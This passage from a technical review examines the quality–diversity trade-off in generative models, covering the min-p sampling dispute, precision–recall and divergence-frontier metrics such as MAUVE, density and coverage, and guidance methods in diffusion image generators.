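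The same study tested whether the likeliest text is also the best. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58, then fell. For an opening about a company's phone menu, a garbled continuation had a log probability of −229, a sensible one −86, and one that mostly repeated the opening −23. Zhang and colleagues call this decline in quality at high likelihoods the likelihood trap. Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond their cut-off overall, although for some openings it was nearly half. Ordinary sampling therefore seldom produces such text, but sampling at very low temperatures readily does. A base model's curve can therefore bend at the low-temperature end too, where both quality and diversity fall, so the lowest temperature in a sweep does not necessarily show a model at its best.

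### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling adjusts its cut-off to the model's confidence. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the likeliest token's:

p(i) ≥ p_base × p_max

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) compares top-p and min-p sampling on a sentence about a rainbow, in which the model has to predict what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, followed by "sunlight" at 8.1%, "water" at 3.4% and many less likely words. Top-p with p = 0.9 still allows "water" and a long list of worse options. Min-p with a p_base of 0.1 sets the cut-off at a tenth of the top word's probability, or 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain.

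Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their main results give the accuracy of Mistral 7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.02% | 29.18% | 36.09% | 35.18% |
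| 1.0 | 25.00% | 25.89% | 27.67% | 30.86% |
| 1.5 | 24.78% | 28.13% | 0.68% | 18.42% |
| 2.0 | 6.47% | 26.34% | 0.00% | 6.21% |
| 3.0 | 0.46% | 24.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When the samplers are compared at the same temperature, min-p scores higher in eight of ten comparisons, sometimes by a huge margin. When each sampler's best result is used instead, the two are about level, at 29.18% against 29.02% on GPQA and 35.18% against 36.09% on GSM8K, with a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. (GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and min-p's result at temperature 2 is hardly better than that.) Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing at fixed temperatures because users commonly pick a specific setting. That is a fair reason if the user needs a high temperature, but a user who wants correct answers would lower it.

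Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, concluded that the evidence doesn't support the claims made for min-p. In the original human study, 54 people rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity. The published analysis omitted the scores for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of the total. At temperature 1 and the more diverse setting, plain sampling scored 7.96 for quality and 7.66 for diversity, and min-p scored 8.02 and 7.74.

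The original paper also pooled all the settings into one significance test. Some settings used top-p with p = 0.1, which usually leaves only one or a few tokens to choose from, and raters scored the diversity of the resulting stories at about 2 out of 10. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the more diverse setting. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after correction for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores and ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only in conditions that scored lower than other available settings.

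Their largest experiment compared samplers after giving each the same amount of tuning. They ran the base and post-trained versions of nine models on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six values of k, p or p_base for samplers that have one. They then drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler, kept the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post of the same title that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a rerun with another format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did best on two Gemma 2 models.

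Min-p clearly protects accuracy when the temperature is fixed at a high value, but it offers little or no advantage in accuracy when every sampler can be tuned. Neither result measures the trade-off with diversity, because a sampler's best accuracy is only the highest point on its curve. The closest evidence to a proper sweep is a plot by Nguyen and colleagues of accuracy on GSM8K against the variety of the correct answers, with 20 settings for each sampler. In that plot, min-p's frontier lies outside top-p's. The re-sweep scored only accuracy, so it doesn't test this result. But the plot covers only one 7-billion-parameter model on one task, which is weak support for a general claim that min-p moves the frontier outward.

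### What a claim of outward movement requires

A method improves the trade-off between quality and diversity only if its curve lies beyond the best curve already available. To show this, researchers need full curves over a shared range of diversity. If the old model's curve stops at six distinct answers in ten and the new model's starts at seven, the plot can't show which model is better at either level. Researchers also need enough samples to tell a real gap from noise, as the 12 separate tests in the min-p dispute showed.

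The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. If quality hardly changes up to a temperature of 1.0, as in Sumita and colleagues' sweep, a baseline fixed at 0.7 could be made more diverse with almost no loss of quality. A new method can then appear to improve the trade-off when it has only added the diversity that the baseline would have gained at a higher temperature. When quality matters most, the baseline should also include top-p, since Zhang and colleagues found that it beat temperature in that setting.

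The quality judge and the diversity measure should play no part in training. Training can exploit a reward model's errors, so a higher score from the same reward model may not reflect an improvement that people would notice. Similarly, a model rewarded for the distance between embeddings could learn phrasings that the embedding model places far apart but that a reader would call the same idea. The problem is milder when a measure is used only to select the final model, as the Fréchet distance was for ScratchGAN.

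Output length must also match, because it affects both quality and diversity scores. Entropy adds up over tokens, so a model with one nat of entropy per token has 100 nats in a 100-token answer and 200 in a 200-token answer, even if the longer answers contain no more ideas. Judges may also prefer longer answers, so some benchmarks correct win rates for length. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing every continuation at 30 tokens, and the ScratchGAN researchers matched the distribution of sentence lengths. A fixed cut-off suits continuations of a news article but would cut off a chat assistant's answer mid-sentence, so for aligned models it is safer to request a set length in the prompt or compare only answers of similar length.

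## Precision, recall and divergence frontiers

Evaluating a temperature sweep requires one score for quality and one for diversity, and with a badly chosen pair, poor text can score as nearly human. Precision and recall provide both scores by comparing the model's output distribution, Q, with a reference distribution, P, which for text is usually human writing. Precision is the share of the model's output that lies within the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model covers. Quality here means resemblance to the reference, so an excellent answer unlike anything in the reference lowers precision.

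*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows why one number is not enough to evaluate a generative model. The paper compares two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities. One produced reasonable faces but too many dark images, and the other produced more varied images with more visible flaws. Their Fréchet inception distances (FIDs), the image counterpart of the Fréchet embedding distance, were 65 and 62. These scores suggest that the two models are about equally good, but don't show that they fail in opposite ways.

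### Precision and recall from supports

The support of a distribution, written Supp, is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. The simplest definitions are:

precision = Q(Supp P)

recall = P(Supp Q)

Suppose the reference P consists of texts on four topics, each with probability 25%. Model Q₁ writes about only two of these topics, equally often. Model Q₂ writes about eight topics equally often, including the four in the reference. Everything Q₁ writes is on a reference topic, so its precision is 1, but it covers the topics of only half the reference texts, so its recall is 0.5. Q₂ has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

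These definitions don't account for how often a model produces each output. A model that gives the four topics probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% has perfect precision and perfect recall, although its effective number of topics is 1.8. The problem is worse for language models, because the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero. Unless a sampler such as top-p removes some tokens, the support contains every possible text and exact recall is always 1.

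### The precision–recall curve

Sajjadi and colleagues take frequencies into account by replacing the pair of numbers with a curve. A model has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ makes up a share α of the model's output and a share β of the reference:

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Here μ is the common part, ν_Q is what the model adds, and ν_P is what it misses. Different choices of μ give different pairs, and the best pairs follow from a formula with one parameter, λ, which can be any positive number:

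α(λ) = Σ min(λP(y), Q(y))

β(λ) = α(λ) / λ

For the model that favours one topic 85% of the time, a recall of 1 requires μ to equal P. The model gives three topics a probability of 5% instead of 25%, so P can make up at most 20% of its output, and precision is 0.2. A precision of 1 requires μ to equal Q, which can make up at most 29% of the reference, so recall is 0.29. The curve therefore shows a loss that can't be seen by comparing the supports alone. For Q₁ and Q₂, the curve adds no information beyond the supports, because each model spreads its probability evenly over the topics it shares with the reference. Q₁, for example, reaches a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 at the same time.

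This curve describes a single model at a single setting, though it looks like the result of a temperature sweep. Its points differ only in how much of the mismatch the comparison counts against precision and how much against recall.

At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal L*, the total probability that P and Q have in common, for which HUSE gives an upper bound. L* is 0.5 for both Q₁ and Q₂, so it does not distinguish them. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) showed that the other points on the curve also combine the two error rates of an optimal classifier, the rate of mistaking model output for reference data and the rate of the reverse mistake.

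To estimate the curve, Sajjadi and colleagues embed real and generated samples with a pretrained network, sort the pooled embeddings into 20 clusters and compare what share of each set falls in each cluster. In one test, the reference set contained five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. A set missing one of those five classes had lower recall, and a set with all five plus an extra class had lower precision. The two sets had very different curves, although their FIDs were similar.

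### Divergence frontiers and MAUVE

Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, generalize this idea by comparing P and Q with a third distribution, R. They look for the distributions R that offer the best compromises, where no alternative is closer to both P and Q. When KL divergence measures closeness, with R as its second argument, these are the mixtures of P and Q:

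R = wP + (1 − w)Q, with w between 0 and 1

The divergence frontier plots KL(Q‖R) against KL(P‖R) for all values of w, and lower values are better. At w = 1, R is the reference, and KL(Q‖R) is large if the model often writes what the reference rarely or never contains. At w = 0, R is the model, and KL(P‖R) is large if the model rarely or never writes what the reference contains.

Djolonga and colleagues define a family of such frontiers using Rényi divergences, which generalize KL divergence with an adjustable order. When the order is infinite and R is the first argument, the frontier is the curve of Sajjadi and colleagues on a logarithmic scale. Djolonga and colleagues proved this for discrete distributions, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) extends the proof to general ones.

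The frontiers for Q₁ and Q₂ can be worked out exactly. For Q₁, the mixture gives each shared topic a probability of (2 − w)/4 and each missed topic w/4, so:

KL(Q₁‖R) = ln [2 / (2 − w)]

KL(P‖R) = −½ ln [w(2 − w)]

For Q₂, each shared topic has a probability of (1 + w)/8 and each extra topic (1 − w)/8, so:

KL(Q₂‖R) = −½ ln [(1 − w)(1 + w)]

KL(P‖R) = ln [2 / (1 + w)]

Replacing w with 1 − w in the formulas for Q₂ gives those for Q₁, with the two divergences exchanged.

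| Share of P in the mixture (w) | KL(Q₁‖R) | KL(P‖R) for Q₁ | KL(Q₂‖R) | KL(P‖R) for Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The two frontiers are mirror images. Each has one end at ln 2, or 0.69, on one axis, and the other end goes to infinity. For Q₁ the infinite value is KL(P‖Q₁), because the model never writes about two of the reference topics. For Q₂ it is KL(Q₂‖P), because the reference lacks four of the model's topics. The plots therefore show which model lacks variety and which one strays from the reference.

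MAUVE, a widely used score for generated text, discards this information. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) converts each divergence d into exp(−c·d), where c is a positive constant, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A divergence of zero becomes 1 and an infinite divergence becomes 0, so a perfect match has an area of 1. The conversion is the same for both axes, so the curves for Q₁ and Q₂ remain mirror images and have equal areas for any c. With c = 1, both areas are about 0.89.

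*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of news articles with a reference set covering world affairs and sport. One set contained only world news, and the other was drawn evenly from world news, sport, business and science. The two sets had almost identical MAUVE scores, but precision and recall distinguished them.

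A single score may track either precision or recall more closely. In an experiment with generated biographies, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that MAUVE correlated with precision. For images, *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID tracks precision more closely when the reference images are alike, as in collections of faces, and recall more closely when they are varied. A better FID may therefore mean greater realism on one dataset and greater variety on another.

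### Estimating the supports with neighbour balls

Neither P nor Q is available as a list of probabilities over topics, so researchers have to estimate precision and recall from samples. The most common method comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, who argued that two numbers are enough to separate quality from coverage. Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted it to text as follows:

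1. Draw 4,000 reference texts and 4,000 model outputs.
2. Convert each text into a vector with the last layer of GPT-2 Large.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pooled vectors vary most, and keep enough of them to retain 90% of the variance.
4. Around each reference vector, draw a ball that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour among the reference vectors. Together the balls approximate the support of P.
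5. Do the same with the model's vectors to approximate the support of Q.
6. Precision is the share of model vectors inside at least one reference ball. Recall is the share of reference vectors inside at least one model ball.

Using this method, they found that instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions.

The method can give a perfect score to a model with no outputs near the main group of reference points. Suppose the reference vectors are points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the ball around each point reaches its second-nearest neighbour. The point at 10 is an outlier, so its ball extends 8 units to reach the point at 2 and covers everything from 2 to 18. A model with outputs at 6, 9, 13 and 16 has a precision of 1, because all four lie in that ball. Its recall is also 1, because its outputs are far apart and their balls are large enough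 to cover every reference point.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, criticized the method for this sensitivity to outliers. They also found that it can fail to recognize two identical distributions. Their alternatives, density and coverage, draw balls only around the reference points:

density = average number of reference balls that contain each output, divided by k

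coverage = share of reference balls that contain at least one output

Here k is the number of neighbours that determines the size of each ball. In the example, each output lies in one ball and k is 2, so density is 0.5. Coverage is 0.2 because four of the five balls are empty. Both scores are now low enough to suggest a problem.

Coverage also has a predictable value when the distributions match. If P and Q are identical and the samples are large and of equal size, each of a reference point's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball around that point contains no generated samples only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with probability (½)^k. Expected coverage is therefore 1 − (½)^k, or about 0.97 for k = 5.

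Density and coverage also have weaknesses. If a model always outputs 1.5 in the example, that output falls inside four of the five balls. The model's density is then 2, and a score above 1 has no clear meaning. Its coverage is 0.8, even though it produces only one output. Improved recall, which uses balls around the model's outputs, would be zero. With thousands of reference texts the balls are much smaller, but Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, point out that a few outputs can still cover a crowded region by lying in many balls at once.

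### Sample size, embedding and reference text

Estimates of precision and recall depend on the number of samples and on k, the number of neighbours used to set the size of the balls. Le Bronnec and colleagues varied the number of texts from one aligned model between 100 and 10,000, and found that both estimates levelled off at about 3,000. Increasing k pushed both towards 1, because larger balls cover more. Comparing scores from studies with different settings is therefore unsafe, even if the studies used the same formula.

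Precision and recall depend on which differences between texts the embedding captures. Two biographies that differ only in the year of birth may have nearly identical vectors, so precision could miss a factual error. Le Bronnec and colleagues report consistent results with other embedding models, but they caution that the choice may still matter. To check the metrics, they had GPT-3.5 rate generated biographies. Precision correlated with its quality ratings, and recall with its judgments of variety in batches of ten texts. The quality comparison excluded instruction-tuned models, whose ratings were uniformly high, so it is weak evidence that precision measures quality in aligned models.

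Depending on the reference text, a difference in style can look like a difference in content. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how varied sets of machine-written mathematics problems were. They had a model rewrite every GSM8K problem once and used the rewritten set as the reference, because the human-written originals differed from the machine-written problems in style as well as in structure. The same problem can arise when aligned models are compared with human writing. If an assistant's recognizable style moves all its vectors away from the human ones, its recall will fall even if its ideas are as varied as people's.

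The scores of Wang and colleagues rest on optimal transport, the least total distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. The scale κ is the average distance between two random reference texts:

fidelity = exp(−average distance from each output to its nearest reference text / κ)

diversity = exp(−(transport distance − that average distance) / κ)

If all topics are equally far apart, Q₁ has a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.51, while Q₂ has a fidelity of 0.51 and a diversity of 1. The model that favours one topic 85% of the time has a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.45, so this method detects lost variety even when no topic has disappeared.

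To test the scores, Wang and colleagues generated seven sets of problems using between 0.1% and 10% of the GSM8K originals, then trained a small model on each set. The diversity score had a correlation of 0.97 with the trained model's accuracy. This is encouraging, but the test used only seven sets, all varied in the same way, so it doesn't show how well the score would compare unrelated models.

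If the reference has only one human text per prompt, recall measures diversity across prompts, not within them. Measuring diversity for a single prompt in the same way would require thousands of human answers to that prompt. Le Bronnec and colleagues had no reference dataset for creative writing, so they used one model's texts as the reference for another's. Measured against Llama-2 70B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. With the roles reversed, Llama had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98. The scores nearly swapped, as expected, because exchanging the two distributions exchanges precision and recall by definition. These scores measure how much the two models' outputs overlap, not how good either model is.

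### Are all the metrics flawed?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current metric of this kind is flawed. They tested six pairs of metrics, including improved precision and recall as well as density and coverage, on artificial distributions where the right behaviour was known in advance. Most tests used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points. Some criteria required a score to move in the right direction, and others required it to be close to 0 or 1 when it should be. Density met 18 of the 30 criteria, more than any other fidelity metric. Improved precision met 11, coverage 13 and improved recall 9.

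No metric passed the test in which both samples grew together. It used two cubes that shared 20% of their volume, so precision and recall should both have been 0.2. None of the scores had stabilized by 1,000 points, and some were still changing at around 10,000. The plateau that Le Bronnec and colleagues saw at 3,000 texts may therefore not hold for other models and tasks. Every metric also failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when the distributions were identical in many others. Räisä and colleagues suspect that ordinary distance hides such a difference, which is a concern for text embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

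One test is especially relevant to preference tuning, which can make answers rare without removing them. The real data had ten clusters, and the researchers gradually reduced the weight of nine of them in the generated data. To pass, a diversity score had to drop at least 0.1 by the time this reduction was 95% complete, among other conditions. Coverage passed and improved recall failed. A study that reports only improved recall could therefore miss part of the loss of diversity.

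Räisä and colleagues conclude that no metric can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, is about 1 for identical distributions but rose to around 200 for mismatched ones in high dimensions. They answer the objection that artificial tests are unrealistic by arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a particular failure may never arise in the data at hand. They accept that an imperfect metric can be very useful if its users know its faults. Their title is broader than their evidence, since they excluded metrics that produce curves and didn't test MAUVE. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, had already shown how to recover whole curves from most two-number methods, which otherwise report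 only the curves' extremes.

In a reply, Salvy and colleagues agree that the existing metrics are flawed and propose fixes. Their Clipped Density limits each ball's radius to the median. In the example on the line, this would shrink the outlier's ball to the range from 8 to 12, so it would contain only one of the four outputs. Clipped Density also caps each output's contribution at 1. Clipped Coverage counts the outputs in each ball, up to k, instead of checking for a single one. Both scores are calibrated to fall in proportion to the share of bad outputs.

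Their results suggest that outliers can distort rankings as well as absolute scores. Among 13 image generators trained on CIFAR-10, RESFLOW had the highest density, at 2.47. Four unusual real photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seems to have two legs, each had more than 10,000 generated images in the balls around them. With clipping, RESFLOW's score fell to 0.00, and PFGM++, whose original density was only 0.65, ranked first.

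On the benchmark of Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Density met 19 of the 30 criteria and Clipped Coverage met 14. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In two of them, it scored 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions, just below the required 0.95. The other two concern a model that, much like Q₂, adds invented clusters while the number of samples stays fixed. The benchmark requires the diversity score to stay high because the model still reaches every real cluster. Salvy and colleagues reply that the score should fall because each real cluster now receives fewer outputs than it should. Better estimation can't settle this disagreement, which is about what coverage means. Counting all four results as passes would raise Clipped Coverage's total to only 18.

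## Truncation and guidance scales in image generators

Image generators have sampling settings that raise quality but reduce variety, much as lowering the temperature does for text. The evidence that this trade-off can be improved is stronger for image generators than for text samplers such as min-p, because researchers have found specific causes of the lost variety and removed some of them.

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and report two scores, FID and the Inception Score. Flawed images and missing variety both raise FID, so lower is better. The Inception Score rises when an image classifier confidently recognizes the subject of each picture. If a generator is given the class as input, the Inception Score doesn't penalize near-identical pictures within a class, so it behaves much like an average of pointwise ratings.

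### The truncation trick

A GAN turns a vector of random numbers into an image. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN called BigGAN with numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When generating images, they redrew any number whose magnitude exceeded a chosen threshold. A threshold of 2 reduces the standard deviation to 0.88, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces it to 0.28. Lowering the threshold makes individual images look better, but the images in each class converge on one typical picture.

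For images of 128 × 128 pixels, BigGAN's curve includes these points:

| Setting | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 98.8 |
| Truncation with the best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 |
| Truncation that matches real photographs on Inception Score | 9.6 | 166.3 |
| Truncation with the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

Mild truncation improves both Inception Score and FID, even though it reduces variety. FID depends on image quality as well as variety, and at first the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety. With the strongest truncation, BigGAN's Inception Score is well above that of real photographs, presumably because some real photographs are unusual and hard to classify.

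Many GANs produce oversaturated images when they receive truncated noise. Only 16% of the models that Brock and colleagues trained in the ordinary way worked with truncated noise, compared with 60% of those trained with a penalty that discourages similar filters within the network. On a larger and more varied dataset, the Inception Score usually peaked at moderate truncation and fell with stronger truncation, just as a base language model's quality can fall at very low temperatures.

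### Guidance with a classifier

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. At each step, its prediction gives the direction in which to change the noisy image x to make it more probable given the label c. This direction is the gradient ∇ log p(x|c), known as the score. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) reports that simple equivalents of a low temperature, such as scaling up the score, produce blurry images.

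Dhariwal and Nichol found a working alternative in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), called classifier guidance:

1. Train a classifier to recognize the class of noisy images.
2. At each sampling step, compute the diffusion model's score for the wanted class.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's log probability for that class, which shows how to change the image to make the classifier more confident.
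4. Multiply this gradient by a guidance scale w and add it to the score.
5. Remove some noise in the resulting direction, then return to step 2.

guided score = ∇ log p(x|c) + w ∇ log p(c|x)

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports precision and recall on ImageNet for an ordinary classifier and for a robust one, trained to withstand small changes designed to fool it:

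| Guidance scale | Precision, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Recall is highest without guidance and falls with each increase in the guidance scale, but the robust classifier gives a better trade-off between precision and recall. At a precision of 0.86, recall is 0.47 with the robust classifier and 0.37 with the ordinary one.

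### Guidance without a classifier

Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which alters an image to fool a classifier. Ho and Salimans asked whether guidance improved FID and the Inception Score only because it fooled the image classifier that both scores depend on. Their method, classifier-free guidance, uses the diffusion model alone.

During training, they randomly remove the label from some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict the noise ε both with and without a label. Sampling then repeats three operations:

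1. Run the network with the label to get the conditional prediction, ε(x,c).
2. Run it without the label to get the unconditional prediction, ε(x).
3. Combine the two, and use the result to remove some noise:

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(x,c) − w ε(x)

The formula moves the conditional prediction further from the unconditional one by w times the difference between them. If the network predicts 0.6 for a pixel with the label and 0.5 without it, a w of 3 gives 0.9. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), so the difference between the two predictions replaces the classifier's gradient.

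With 256 sampling steps at 128 × 128 pixels, the scores moved as follows:

| w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

(The paper's text says that FID decreases between the two extremes, but its tables show it rising once w passes 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the image size.)

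Guidance weights of w = 0 and w = 1 give similar FIDs, but their Inception Scores differ by a factor of more than three. As with the celebrity-face GANs of Sajjadi and colleagues, FID alone doesn't show the difference between the settings, which is that w = 0 gives more variety and w = 1 gives clearer images.

The diffusion model's curve also lies well outside that of BigGAN-deep. At its strongest truncation, BigGAN-deep has an Inception Score of 253 and an FID of 25, while the diffusion model reaches 249 with an FID of 4.67 at w = 0.7. The trade-off curve measured for one kind of model may therefore not apply to other kinds.

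### Why guidance is not sampling from a sharpened distribution

The guidance formula suggests that the images come from a sharpened distribution, proportional to:

p(x|c)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) explains why guidance does not correctly sample from a sharpened distribution of clean images. A correct sampler would sharpen that distribution first, then add noise and learn the scores of the noisy versions. Guidance adds noise first and sharpens each noisy distribution separately, which gives different scores. Token-level temperature has a similar problem.

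The difference can be large even if every prediction is perfect. Suppose an image is a single number. With the label, the values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and without it they have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. If both distributions are normal, the standard deviations after guidance are:

sharpened distribution: 1 / √(1 + 0.75w)

guided sampling: 1 / 2^w

These are 0.76 and 0.5 at w = 1, and 0.55 and 0.13 at w = 3, so guided sampling removes far more variety than sampling from the sharpened distribution would. Real networks add a further mismatch, because the difference between two imperfect predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

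### Guidance at middle noise levels only

In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) traced much of the lost variety to the first sampling steps, when the image is still mostly noise. In a one-dimensional example with perfect predictions, guidance at these steps pushed samples outside the distribution and almost entirely removed one of its two peaks. Switching guidance off at high noise levels restored the missing peak.

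Real models behave similarly. At high noise levels, guidance steers images towards a handful of templates per prompt. At middle levels it makes details crisper, and at low levels it has little effect. The researchers therefore apply guidance only when the noise level σ lies between two limits, and use the plain conditional prediction otherwise. (They and most later researchers report 1 + w as the guidance scale, so that 1 means no guidance. The scales below follow this convention.)

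They tested the method on EDM2, a family of diffusion models, using 512 × 512 ImageNet images. For the largest model, the best FID came from guiding only 6 of the 32 steps, with σ between 0.19 and 1.61. FID fell from 1.81 to 1.40, while the best guidance scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0. Sampling also takes less computation, because unguided steps need only one run of the network.

FID could improve through image quality alone, but the researchers also plotted precision against recall for guidance scales from 1 to 4. Compared with ordinary guidance, the limited interval improved recall with little effect on precision. This is good evidence that the trade-off curve moved outward, although precision and recall have the weaknesses that Räisä and colleagues found. The evidence for Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, is less formal. The researchers chose the interval by eye and showed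 example images, which kept more variety and had more natural colours.

### Guidance by a weaker version of the same model

Classifier-free guidance improves images even where the label should make little difference. Karras and colleagues attribute this to errors shared by the conditional and unconditional predictions. Diffusion training heavily penalizes a model for missing any of the training images, so the model tries to cover rare kinds of image that it hasn't learnt well, and some of those outputs are broken. The unconditional model has a harder task and makes similar but larger errors. In the small EDM2 model, FID is 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. Guidance moves the image away from the unconditional prediction, and therefore away from these errors as well as towards the most typical examples of its class.

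Their method, autoguidance, keeps the first effect and removes the second. It replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a smaller, less-trained model that receives the same label:

guided prediction = strong model + (scale − 1) × (strong model − weak model)

Guidance changes the output only where the two models' predictions differ, and the difference points away from the weak model's errors. It doesn't systematically favour typical images, because both models are trained to match the same distribution.

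With each method at its best settings, the FIDs on 512 × 512 images were:

| Method | Small EDM2 model | Largest EDM2 model |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Classifier-free guidance in a limited interval | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

For the small model, the guiding model received a sixteenth of the training, which added 3.6% to the training compute. Reducing the guide's training mattered more than reducing its size, with an FID of 1.51 when only the training differed and 2.13 when only the size did.

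An experiment supports the explanation. Karras and colleagues damaged a good model by randomly disabling 5% of its units, a technique called dropout, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding it with a copy that had 10% dropout brought the FID back to 2.55. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise in its input, guidance didn't help. The weak model must therefore make the same kinds of error as the strong one for guidance to help.

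The evidence on how autoguidance affects variety is weaker than the evidence for limited-interval guidance. Karras and colleagues show pictures in which ordinary guidance turns an unusual palace into an idealized one, while autoguidance preserves more of the original composition. But they left measuring precision and recall to future work, and their FID scores alone don't show how much of the improvement is in variety.

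Developers of large image generators seldom release the early, smaller versions that autoguidance needs. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes running the main model a second time with dropout switched on and using this second run as the weak model. Karras and colleagues, however, had reported that degrading the main model to create the weak one did not work at all in their tests.

### Adding noise to the label

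Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, also weaken the label's influence early in sampling, but they do it by corrupting the label. A network represents a class or prompt as a vector y, and their condition-annealed diffusion sampler (CADS) replaces it at each step with:

ŷ = √γ · y + s · √(1 − γ) · n

Here n is fresh random noise, s sets its strength, and γ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. At first the network receives only noise in place of the label, so the composition can develop in many directions. By the final steps it receives the true label and adjusts the image to match it. The method requires no retraining.

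The main comparison fixes the guidance scale at a high value, between 4 and 9 depending on the task. The last column gives the Vendi score, an effective number of different images per label or prompt:

| Task | Precision | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photographs from a pose | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.48 | 1.04 → 2.31 |
| Full-body photographs from a pose | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.17 → 0.43 | 1.22 → 1.65 |
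| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.62 | 5.07 → 7.98 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.28 → 0.52 | 4.88 → 7.75 |
| Faces of a given person | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 1.71 → 2.44 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 4.80 → 6.41 |

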